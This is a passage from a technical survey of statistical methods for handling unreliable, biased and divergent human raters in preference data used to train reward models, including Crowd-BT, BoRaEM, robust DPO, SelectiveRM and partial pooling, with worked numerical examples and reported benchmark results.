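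Ferrara and colleagues' BARP, from 2024, puts the bias inside the logistic curve. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula as

P(s picks i) = σ(g + θ_s(δ_i − δ_j))

Here δ_i is 1 if item i belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, and θ_s is the amount that rater s adds to the score of every item in the group. If the group is long answers and θ_s is 1.5, this is the length bias from the pasta example. BARP has no reliability parameter, so it can describe a rater who favours a group but not one who is careless.

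### What comparisons determine about raters

In the heterogeneous model, as with a single β, only the product of β_s and the gap g is identifiable. Data from several raters determine the ratios of their reliabilities but not the scale. If one rater picks A over B 73% of the time and another does so 62% of the time, the products are about 1 and 0.5, so the first rater is twice as reliable as the second. But their β values could be 1 and 0.5 with a gap of 1, or 2 and 1 with a gap of 0.5.

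Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention. After each round of fitting, they shift the scores to an average of zero, rescale them to a root-mean-square of 1, and rescale every β to keep the products unchanged. A β of 0.8 therefore describes a rater relative to the spread of the items in one dataset. The same person would get a higher β on items that differ more, so β values are not comparable across datasets.

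Crowd-BT does not leave the scale open in this way, because η puts a ceiling on the probabilities that rescaling the scores cannot reproduce. Separating η from the scores then depends on the logistic curve having exactly the right shape. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit. To keep all the scores finite, Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item with one win and one loss against every real item.

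Like Dawid-Skene, both models also have a mirror-image solution, with all the scores reversed and either every β negated or every η changed to 1 − η. To select the intended solution, Chen and colleagues start with η = 1 for everyone, assuming that most raters are good, and Shejole and colleagues start with β = 0.8. If there might be too many bad raters, Chen and colleagues suggest setting the starting values from a few pairs with known answers. Where no expert is available, they would treat a pair as known if more than ten raters have compared it and at least 90% of them agree. Such pairs are useful for finding careless raters, but they contain no outside information, so a mistake made by nine raters in ten would be treated as a known answer.

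In BARP, adding 1 to the score of every long answer and subtracting 1 from every rater's θ does not change any of the probabilities. The comparisons can therefore show that one rater favours long answers more than another does, but not whether the average rater favours them too much. A prior that keeps θ small resolves this ambiguity by selecting the solution in which raters have little bias on average.

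### The BoRaEM algorithm

Shejole and colleagues' own method, BoRaEM, dates from August 2026 and is a new way of fitting the heterogeneous model. The likelihood is awkward to maximise because the unknown β multiplies the unknown scores inside a logistic curve. BoRaEM adds a hidden weight for each label, chosen so that the log-likelihood becomes a simple quadratic in the scores when the β values stay fixed, and in the β values when the scores stay fixed. The E-step computes the expected weight:

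κ = tanh(βg/2) / (2βg)

This equals 1/4 for an even pair and falls as the pair becomes more lopsided. The M-step alternates between solving for the scores and updating each rater:

β_s = ½ Σ d / (Σ κd² + 1)

The sums run over the rater's labels, and d is the score of the chosen item minus the score of the rejected one. A rater who mostly picks higher-scoring items has a positive total and so a positive β. The total is close to zero for a rater who picks at random, and negative for one who mostly picks lower-scoring items. The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior centred on zero, which matters most for raters with few labels. If the scores are fixed and differ by 1 in every pair, a rater who picks the better item 8 times out of 10 gets a β of about 0.90, and one who does so 80 times out of 100 gets 1.31. Without the prior, both would get 1.39. Unlike partial pooling, this prior pulls new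 raters towards zero, the value for random clicking.

On the larger of the paper's two real datasets, BoRaEM took about 7 seconds, compared with 83 for the older gradient-based fit of the same model and 138 for Crowd-BT. Like other EM algorithms, it can stop at a local maximum. Shejole and colleagues prove that the M-step comes close to its own optimum, but only for scores between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, an ordinary rater with β = 1 picks the higher-scored item only 55% of the time, even in the most lopsided pair, so the proof does not cover most practical data.

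### Tests on faces and reading passages

Comparisons of people's ages make a good test because the right answers are known. The FaceAge dataset contains 9,150 faces, and 4,091 raters made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. In a second dataset, 624 raters made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, with standardised reading levels as the reference. Shejole and colleagues measured the results by the percentage of pairs in the right order and by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

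| Method | Faces, tau | Faces, % right | Passages, tau | Passages, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 79.01 | 0.3407 | 68.04 |
| BARP | 0.5769 | 79.08 | 0.3435 | 68.19 |
| FactorBT | 0.5785 | 79.16 | 0.3676 | 69.47 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 79.17 | 0.3779 | 70.02 |
| Heterogeneous, gradient fit | 0.5793 | 79.20 | 0.3688 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 79.21 | 0.3698 | 69.59 |

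On the faces, the best rater model improved on plain Bradley-Terry by only 0.0041, which means it put about two more pairs per thousand in the right order. The last two rows show the same rater model fitted in two different ways, so the 0.0002 difference between them is not evidence that one rater model is better than another.

The gain is small partly because the dataset's compilers had already removed careless raters, using test pairs with large age differences. If the remaining raters are similarly reliable, the heterogeneous model is nearly the same as the plain one. Each face also appears in about 55 comparisons on average, so much of the remaining noise averages out without weighting.

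Another possible reason is that most raters share some errors. Suppose a woman of 50 looks 40. Raters will tend to agree that she is younger than a man of 45, so their estimated reliability will not fall, and all six models will give her face too low a score. We don't know how much of the gap between 0.58 and a perfect correlation comes from such faces, since part of it is ordinary noise. The small gain shows only that reweighting the raters made little difference, not that they were accurate.

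On the passages, Crowd-BT gained 0.037 over the plain model, about nine times the largest gain on the faces. The paper found no record of anyone screening out bad raters from this dataset, which may explain some of the difference. Bugakova and colleagues tested an earlier selection of 13,856 comparisons from the same data and found FactorBT more accurate than Crowd-BT, the reverse of the order in the table. Both papers found that the two models beat plain Bradley-Terry, so the evidence for modelling raters here is stronger than the evidence for any particular rater model.

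### Artificial spammers

The gains are much larger when researchers deliberately add bad raters. Shejole and colleagues added artificial raters to the face data until they made up 44% of all raters. These raters clicked at random, always chose the same side, or always chose the wrong answer, and a further test combined all three types. The plain model and BARP lost much of their accuracy. The heterogeneous models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

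When a fraction f of raters reverse their choices, the better item's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2f. For example, at a gap of 1, ordinary raters pick the better item 73% of the time. If 44% of the raters reverse their answers, the overall share falls to 53%, and a plain model estimates that the items are almost equal. A model that gives these raters a negative β can correct for the reversal and use their labels as evidence.

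These tests show that the models can find the kinds of rater they describe. An artificial spammer behaves the same way on every item, so a single parameter captures this exactly. A real rater may read short answers carefully and skim long ones, or know a lot about cooking and nothing about physics. A single β will then be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

Bugakova and colleagues tested several models on comparisons of search results, collected on a platform belonging to the search company Yandex. Raters there tend to favour Yandex's pages, which some can recognise by their design. In one dataset, they compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google should clearly win. When they added artificial raters who always chose the left side, only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry kept Google ahead throughout. In a second dataset, they compared Yandex's results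 for a query such as "Tom and Jerry" with Google's results for a spoiled query such as "Tom". When they added a mixture of artificial raters, some always choosing left and others always choosing Yandex, only FactorBT and Crowd-BT gave the right winner. Crowd-BT was the more stable, even though it models neither bias. Bugakova and colleagues could not explain this and called for further study.

Rater models can also do worse than plain Bradley-Terry because they have more parameters to estimate. Shejole and colleagues found this in simulations with few comparisons and no reversed raters. With 500 raters and 2,000 comparisons, for example, each rater provides only four labels. When the simulations included reversed raters, the rater models did better even with little data. The choice of model therefore depends on both the amount of data and how bad the worst raters are likely to be.

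### Correcting for noise without rater identities

Many preference datasets do not record who gave each label, and others have only one or two labels from each rater. Researchers cannot estimate each rater's reliability from such data, but they can still assume that a fraction ε of all labels are flipped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this assumption in *Provably Robust DPO* to correct the training loss.

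Let ℓ be the ordinary loss for a label as recorded, −log σ(g), where g is now the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. Let ℓ_flipped be the loss if the label were reversed, −log σ(−g). The aim is to find a combination uℓ − vℓ_flipped whose average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label. Call the loss on the correct label a and the loss on the reversed label b. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives ua − vb, and wrong with probability ε, which gives ub − va. The average is

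a · [(1 − ε)u − εv] + b · [εu − (1 − ε)v]

The first bracket must equal 1 and the second must equal 0. Solving the two equations gives u = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and v = ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ_flipped] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε = 0.2 and the better answer leads by 1, the uncorrected loss is a = 0.313 for a correct label and b = 1.313 for a wrong one. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6 = −0.020 for a correct label and (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313)/0.6 = 1.647 for a wrong one. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the loss on clean data. Without the correction, the average would be 0.513.

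Chowdhury and colleagues apply this mainly to DPO and call the result robust DPO. In DPO, g depends on how much training has raised the probability of each answer. The same formula works for a reward model. It makes the effects of wrong labels cancel on average but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

A common alternative, label smoothing, has a plus sign where the correction has a minus sign:

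(1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ_flipped

The corrected loss and label smoothing have quite different effects. Suppose 90% of raters would choose A if nobody made a mistake, and 20% of labels are then flipped at random. The recorded share for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. With unlimited data, ordinary training fits this 74%, and the corrected loss recovers 90%. Label smoothing gives 64%, because it in effect flips another 20% of the labels. Smoothing discourages extreme scores, which can help when a model would otherwise memorise individual labels, but it does not undo the noise.

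The corrected loss has the opposite weakness. It simplifies to ℓ − εg/(1 − 2ε), which keeps falling as g grows, so a flexible model that sees each pair once could reduce it indefinitely by widening every recorded winner's lead. The proofs rule this out by assuming bounded scores. Another approach is to fit Crowd-BT with the same η = 1 − ε for every label. Given the right ε and unlimited data, this also recovers the 90%, and its loss is bounded below.

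Noise also makes the data less informative, even after a perfect correction. Chowdhury and colleagues show that when a fraction ε of labels are wrong, matching the accuracy of clean data takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is about 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong and 25 times when 40% are wrong. Reversed raters shrink the majority's lead by the same factor, 1 − 2ε.

In their first experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews. They labelled 10,000 pairs with an automatic sentiment score, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for DPO with label smoothing. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model instead. The scores were then 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with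 smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless conversations, with ε set to 0.1, robust DPO improved the win rate of a Llama 2 model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing. The film experiment is close to a best case for the method because the researchers flipped the labels themselves, at random and at a known rate.

### Why the noise rate must come from elsewhere

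In real data, the flip rate ε is unknown and cannot be determined from the labels on a single pair. If 74% of labels favour A, the share without noise could be 74% with ε = 0, 80% with ε = 0.1, or 90% with ε = 0.2. If ε is the same for all pairs, the only firm limit is that it cannot exceed the smallest minority share on any pair. A pair that splits 95 to 5 would rule out a flip rate above 5%, but observing such a split requires many labels on one pair, and most datasets have only a few.

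Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known. In practice, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held out from training. But the held-out labels contain the same noise, so a model that predicts 74% will match them better than one that predicts the correct 90%. To choose ε for accuracy rather than fit to the noise, researchers need some pairs whose labels they have independent reason to trust.

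The correction also assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose the flip rate is 5% on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, and the correction uses the average of 20%. On an easy pair where 95% of raters would prefer A, the recorded share is 90.5%, which the correction turns into 118%. No score gap can produce a probability above 100%, so training pushes the gap upwards without limit. On a hard pair where 70% would prefer A, the recorded share is 56%, and the correction raises it only to 60%.

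The correction makes the estimate worse when most labels on a pair are wrong. In the pasta example, 73% of raters would choose the accurate answer if they ignored length, but with the length bias only 38% do. Correcting for a 20% flip rate changes the 38% to 30%, which is further from the truth. The method treats minority labels as more likely to be wrong, but here the minority is right. A separate ε for each pair would avoid the problem, but it can't be estimated from one label per pair.

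### Dropping labels that do not fit

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, try to allow for noise that varies between items by leaving out suspicious labels. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on ratings of single answers, not on comparisons. It borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here one distribution consists of the recorded ratings and the other of the reward model's predictions. Matching the rating of answer i to the prediction for answer j costs

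‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

The first term is the squared distance between numerical representations of the two texts, and the second is the loss between the recorded rating and the prediction. Both are small when the texts are similar and the rating agrees with the prediction. Standard optimal transport has to match every rating, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the ratings, usually one minus the estimated noise rate, and the reward model does not learn from the rest. If ten similar explanations of boiling points have high ratings and an eleventh has a low one, the low rating is the most likely to be left unmatched.

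Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three public datasets after converting the ratings to binary labels and flipping 20% of them. On unflipped test labels, the average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 for HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 for UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 for PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectiveRM also had a lower squared error than 15 other noise-handling methods, though the best of them came within 0.001 on UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues set the flip rates by label rather than by item, so these gains are only weak evidence about item-dependent noise.

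The method assumes that correct ratings are more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when errors are systematic. If raters routinely overrate long answers, the inflated ratings agree with one another and stay in the training data. The rare rater who marks a long answer down for a false claim is then the outlier.

### Estimated noise rates in public datasets

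Pan and colleagues also estimated the amount of noise in five well-known datasets using a separate tool, Cleanlab. It compares each recorded label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that label, and flags labels that conflict with a confident prediction.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
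| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A flag means that a label was hard to predict from the text. The rater may have made a mistake or had an unusual but sincere preference, or the prediction may be wrong. If the two labels are equally common, a model that has learned nothing will disagree with about half of the raters' choices, so a flag rate near 48% may be due to a weak model as much as to unreliable raters.

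The format of the data probably matters too. The three datasets with low figures contain scores or severity levels for single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain choices between two answers. A mediocre answer can win against a bad one and lose to a good one. If the model receives only one answer at a time, as the number of samples for HH-RLHF suggests, it cannot reliably predict the outcome even when every rater chose correctly.

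The figures are therefore a poor guide to ε. Chowdhury and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for HH-RLHF, the collection of helpful-harmless conversations, which is a quarter of the share that Cleanlab flagged. By their formula, training needs about 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 0.1 as it does with clean labels, and about 20 times as much at 0.39.

Labels can also be wrong when the estimated noise rate is low. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, and if GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers, its ratings would be easier to predict and Cleanlab would flag fewer of them. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low rates to justify using UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable ground truth in their own tests. Those tests measure how well SelectiveRM removes the flips they added, but any consistent error in the original ratings remains in the ground truth.

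## Lasting differences between raters in scale use, error and values

A reliability parameter measures how closely a rater follows the group's scores, but not how the rater departs from them. A strict rater who scores every answer 20 points lower than a colleague does may be just as careful, and a rater who always picks the shorter answer may prefer short answers. Other models estimate and keep these lasting tendencies so that researchers can predict what a particular person would choose.

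### Scale use and partial pooling

When people score answers from 0 to 100, some put nearly everything between 60 and 80 and others use the whole scale. The simplest model of this gives each rater a slope and an offset:

score = slope × reward + offset + noise

A reward model gives each answer a reward that is the same for all raters. If the reward is 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B, a rater with slope 10 and offset 50 scores them at about 70 and 60. A rater with slope 25 and offset 20 scores them at about 70 and 45. Both prefer A, but averaging their raw scores would give the second rater more influence over the gap between the answers' average scores.

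As with confusion matrices, a separate line for each rater is unreliable when ratings are few, so researchers use partial pooling:

pooled estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of one rater's estimate. Suppose τ² is 4 and V is 12 for the offsets, so ω is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. A rater who seems to score 10 points above average is treated as 2.5 points above. With four times as many ratings, V falls to 3 and ω rises to 0.57, so a rater with the same 10-point estimate is treated as 5.7 points above average.

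This ω minimises the expected squared error, which is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². In the example the error is 3, compared with 12 for the rater's own estimate and 4 for the group average. Researchers can estimate τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the raw estimates. If the raw estimates have a variance of 16 and sampling error accounts for 12, the remaining 4 is real variation between raters.

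### PEBS and the PRISM ratings

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this method to reward models. The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's choices, fitted a line (a slope and an offset) for each of 1,394 raters, and predicted scores left out of the fit. The typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with partial pooling. The total reduction is 8.6%, and most of it comes from giving each rater a separate line.

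Pooling matters more when data are scarce. The pooled lines beat the common line once each rater had five ratings, while the separate lines needed 20 ratings per rater to match it. With about three ratings per rater, pooling did worse than the common line. The gain also shrinks in harder tests, to 7.55% when predicting later ratings from earlier ones and 5.88% when predicting whole conversations left out of the fit.

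PEBS did not improve predictions of which answer a rater would choose. Accuracy was 68.34% with either the common line or the pooled lines. When one rater compares two answers, the offset cancels because it applies to both, and a positive slope changes the size of the gap but not its sign. One rater had a slightly negative slope, but this did not change the measured accuracy. For choices, the slope plays the same role as the reliability parameter β in the heterogeneous model.

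Raj also relabelled the training pairs with the corrected scores and trained new models on them. This raised accuracy on unseen raters by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The correction doesn't change the order within a rater's pair, so some of this gain may come from replacing inconsistent human choices with the reward model's predictions.

PEBS mostly learns each rater's average score, and very little about what the rater likes. In an ablation, Raj shuffled the rewards so that they were unrelated to the answers. The gain from the offsets remained, because a strict rater gives low scores whatever the answer, but the gain from the slopes depends on real rewards. With the real rewards, pooled offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46% and pooled slopes alone by 0.74%.

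The method also worked on PluriHarms, where 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were, and reduced the error by 9.66%. It failed on MultiPref, whose raters gave their preferences on a five-point scale. A formula that had predicted the gain to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets predicted an 18% gain there, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes this to the assumption that ratings vary continuously and follow a normal distribution.

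With two other language models, Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B, the method more than doubled the prediction error for one attribute, coherence. The "raters" in these tests were five scoring attributes from HelpSteer2, such as coherence and verbosity, rather than people. The failures are therefore a reason for caution about the reward models, but they are only weak evidence about differences between people.

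Partial pooling improved predictions for 71.9% of the PRISM raters and worsened them for 28.1%. It moves estimates furthest towards the average for unusual raters with few ratings, so Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when their views matter to a decision. The average may also be wrong. If the average rater scores 10 points too high, an accurate rater has an offset of −10, and pooling moves the estimate of that offset towards zero, the offset of the average rater.

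### Networks with one output per rater

A slope and an offset cannot describe two raters who prefer different answers. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used a neural network with a separate output for each rater. All the outputs share the layers that process the text, which learn from the whole dataset, while each output learns only from its own rater's labels. In the simplest version, the prediction for rater j and text x is

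P(rater j says yes) = σ(w_j · h(x) + c_j)

Here h(x) is a list of numbers that the shared layers compute from the text, w_j contains the rater's weight for each number, and c_j is an offset. If h(x) contained only one number, this would be the slope-and-offset model inside a logistic curve. With two or more numbers, raters can rank the same answers differently.

Suppose the two numbers measure accuracy and detail. In the pasta example, A leads by 1 on accuracy and B leads by 1 on detail. A rater with weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for detail sees A ahead by 1.5 and chooses A 82% of the time. A rater with the two weights swapped chooses A 18% of the time.

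Davani and colleagues argue that majority voting also makes the labels inconsistent. If mostly strict raters see one sentence and mostly lenient raters see a similar one, the majority may label only the first as hate speech. On seven subjective tasks, their networks predicted labels as well as or better than the baseline models. The spread of the networks' outputs tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty.

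The drawback is that each output learns from only one person's labels, and a new rater has no output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. The group models outperformed both majority voting and individual rater models on several subjective tasks, and needed fewer resources to train than a model for every rater. Grouping is another way to use other people's labels when estimating a rater's judgments, but it pulls the estimate towards similar raters instead of towards everyone.

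### Choosing a jury

Developers who can predict individual raters' judgments still have to decide whose predictions to use. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer makes this choice explicitly by allocating seats on a jury to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts each juror's verdict and averages the verdicts within each jury. The final result is the median of those averages.

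Suppose the model predicts that 90% of cooks and 30% of physicists would choose B in the pasta example. A jury with six of each would on average give B 60% of its votes, while one with three cooks and nine physicists would give it 45%. The verdict therefore depends on how the seats are allocated. In an ordinary majority vote, the mix of raters depends on who happened to take the job. Jury learning doesn't determine which allocation is right, and if all the available raters make the same mistake, every jury will repeat it.

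### Group bias

Models of group bias use characteristics such as age or gender to estimate the tendencies that members of a group share. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found consistent biases within demographic groups in several datasets. They modeled these biases with GroupAnno, which they fitted using an extended EM algorithm. On artificial and real data, GroupAnno did better than competing methods both at combining labels and at training models on them.

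Group information is most useful for a rater with few labels. In the partial-pooling example, the offset estimated from the rater's own ratings alone is 10. If the average offset in the rater's group is 6, τ² within the group is still 4 and V is 12, the pooled estimate is 6 + 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 7, instead of 2.5. This is an improvement if the group really differs and the rater is typical of it, but it gives an atypical member a tendency they may not have.

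In PRISM, demographics explained very little of the variation in how people used the scale. Raj compared the slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Groups may matter more for particular items. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cites evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. A single offset for each group would miss this effect, because it depends on both the rater and the target.

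### Mixtures of rater types

If researchers don't know which characteristics matter, they can try to discover types of rater from the labels. In a mixture model, type k makes up a share π_k of the raters and has its own scores r_k:

P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k · σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

This works well when the data show which labels came from the same rater. Suppose one type of rater picks the shorter answer 90% of the time, the other picks it 10% of the time, and the two types are equally common. If a rater picks the shorter answer in four out of five pairs, the odds are 729 to 1 that they belong to the first type. The EM algorithm can use such odds to estimate each type's scores.

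Without rater identities, every label might come from a different person. Suppose that half of the raters firmly prefer shorter answers and the other half firmly prefer longer ones. If they compare a short, a medium and a long answer in pairs, each of the three pairs splits 50 to 50. The same happens if every rater is indifferent, so no number of single comparisons could distinguish the two explanations.

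*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains the proof of Raheja and Pochhi's statement that identifying hidden types takes rankings of three or more answers. In the example, firm raters produce only two of the six possible rankings, while indifferent raters produce all six equally often. Two linked choices would also reveal the difference, because a firm rater who picks short over medium always picks medium over long, while an indifferent rater does so half the time.

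*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous comparisons of at least five items almost always determine a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry types. This is plausible because five items give ten pair probabilities, while the model has nine unknowns: four score gaps for each type and the share of one type. Four items give only six probabilities for seven unknowns.

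"Almost always" leaves out exceptional cases. For example, if two equally common types have exactly opposite scores, raters split evenly on every pair, however many items there are. The result also depends on knowing that there are two types and that both follow the logistic curve. In chatbot data, nobody knows the number of types in advance. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two artificial raters without using their identities, but only after choosing the correct model of how they behaved.

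### What a single score loses

A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone might not need the types, only the average of their rewards. But Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine even how this average ranks the answers, and give an example in which ordinary training gets it wrong. Three equally common types assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

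| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But a medium summary beats a short one with probabilities of 73%, 5% and 73% for the three types of rater, an average of 50.3%, and the average is the same against a long one. A single Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks medium first, although its average reward is the lowest. This happens because the logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

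Linking two labels from the same rater allows a partial correction for differences between raters. If half of all labels favour A and 45% of raters choose A both times, the variance of the choice probability across raters is 0.45 − 0.5², or 0.20. If every rater had a 50% chance of choosing A, only 25% would choose it twice and the variance would be zero. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to adjust the DPO loss. In a small simulation, the adjustment brought the trained model closer to the one that maximises the average reward.

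Shirali and colleagues also tested a correction that requires a label from every type of rater on every pair. They simulated three types, who liked long, short and medium-length conversations, and trained only on labels that all three agreed on. The resulting reward model matched the types' average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For DPO the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. The simulation could keep drawing labels until the types agreed, but real data collection would have to discard every pair they disagreed on. With more than three types, no loss of this direct kind that uses those pairs is guaranteed to find the right model. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

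### How well models predict individual raters

PEBS is no longer the most accurate method on PRISM. Raj compares it with P-GenRM, a 2026 method that learns typical users from the data and matches each person to them. On whole conversations held out from training, P-GenRM reduced the error by 8.13% and PEBS by 5.88%. Unlike P-GenRM, PEBS needs no extra computation when making predictions.

Predicting choices remains difficult even for the leading reward models, the best of which was right 75.9% of the time on a 2026 benchmark of individual preferences that Raj also cites. Recalibrating each person's scale can't raise this figure, for the same reason that it left PRISM accuracy at 68.34%. To do better, a model has to learn what each person values. Even then, it can't predict choices that the person would make differently on another day, so the highest possible accuracy is probably below 100%.

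### Error or legitimate difference

Researchers disagree about what lasting differences between raters mean. Munir and colleagues argue that statistical models often wrongly treat pluralism as error, and that developers should record the range of views instead of looking for one right answer. In their review, workers in insecure jobs sometimes give the label they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. If so, high agreement may result from how the job is organised.

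The opposing argument is that people can be consistently wrong. A rater who believes in the spoonful of salt will choose B every time, and preserving that vote does not make the answer more accurate. Shirali and colleagues note that a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual preferences. Neither argument applies to every task, so researchers need evidence about the labels they are using.

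In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) trace each label to a shared meaning of the item, the rater's own interpretation of it, the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies and momentary noise. They tested this framework on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs for which four raters judged whether one sentence implied the other and explained their labels. Two months later, the same raters judged whether the labels and explanations made sense, without knowing whose they were.

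A typical rater rejected about 7% of their own labels, which is good evidence of error because it doesn't rely on anyone else's standard. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, though Chew and colleagues defined ambiguity partly from the labels themselves. But the odds that raters rejected their own labels were about a third lower for those items, so much of the disagreement on them came from judgments the raters still stood by.

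Chew and colleagues then divided the variation in these later judgments, measured on the log-odds scale, into four parts:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Particular pairs of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| The person who gave the label | 0.02 | 1% |

If all raters shared the same idea of the right answer and only the difficulty of the items varied, disagreement should depend mainly on the item. If raters had different but coherent interpretations, some pairs should regularly accept each other's labels and reject other raters' labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data lean towards individual interpretations.

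The figures support a more mixed conclusion. The largest part is strictness, which resembles an offset and can differ even when raters agree on the right answer. The variance for particular pairs of people is the clearest sign of different interpretations, and it is a quarter of the variance for items. All the figures for people are uncertain because there were only four raters. Chew and colleagues warn that two raters may agree regularly because they use the same faulty shortcut or because both are experts.

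Repeating the question can at least separate noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, derive a simple formula:

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = D/2

D is the variance, across raters, of each rater's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B. Suppose a pair splits evenly, so that two raters disagree half the time. If no rater changes their answer when asked again, D is 1 and the raters are firmly divided. If 20% of answers change, D is 0.6. If each rater changes their answer half the time, D is 0 and the split is all noise.

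With 100 raters who answer twice, an estimate of 0.6 would typically be off by about 0.08. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent apart from the rater's lasting tendencies. If a rater remembers the first answer and repeats it, noise will look like a stable preference, so the second question should come much later. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting some raters say that they have no preference. Raters without a preference may pick at random when they must choose, and repeated questions alone cannot distinguish them from raters who have a preference but make mistakes.

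A high D is compatible with both sides of the dispute, because false beliefs can persist just as values do. In the pasta example, researchers could tell the raters who chose B that a spoonful of salt hardly changes the boiling point, then ask them again. Those who switch to A were probably relying on the false claim, while those who still choose B for its tips have different priorities. Some raters might switch only because they think the researchers want them to. Researchers could estimate how many by giving a comparison group a correction unrelated to either answer.

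## Raters with false beliefs, inconsistent choices or no settled preference

When researchers cannot correct a rater's false belief and ask again, they can include the belief in the model. Suppose they know that a rater trusts the spoonful of salt. The rater's choice of answer B then shows that they like useful tips in an answer that seems free of mistakes, but not how much they would mind a mistake they had noticed. To draw such conclusions systematically, researchers write a program that predicts what a person with given values, beliefs and habits would choose. They then work backward from the observed choices to the values, beliefs and habits that would make those choices likely.

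### A model of planning and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model of this kind for people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. The chance of each action a follows the softmax rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · EU(a))

EU(a) is the action's expected utility, or the benefit the person expects from it now and later. The reliability parameter β works as before. With only two actions, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model with expected utilities in place of scores.

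The model multiplies a benefit that lies d steps in the future by

1/(1 + kd)

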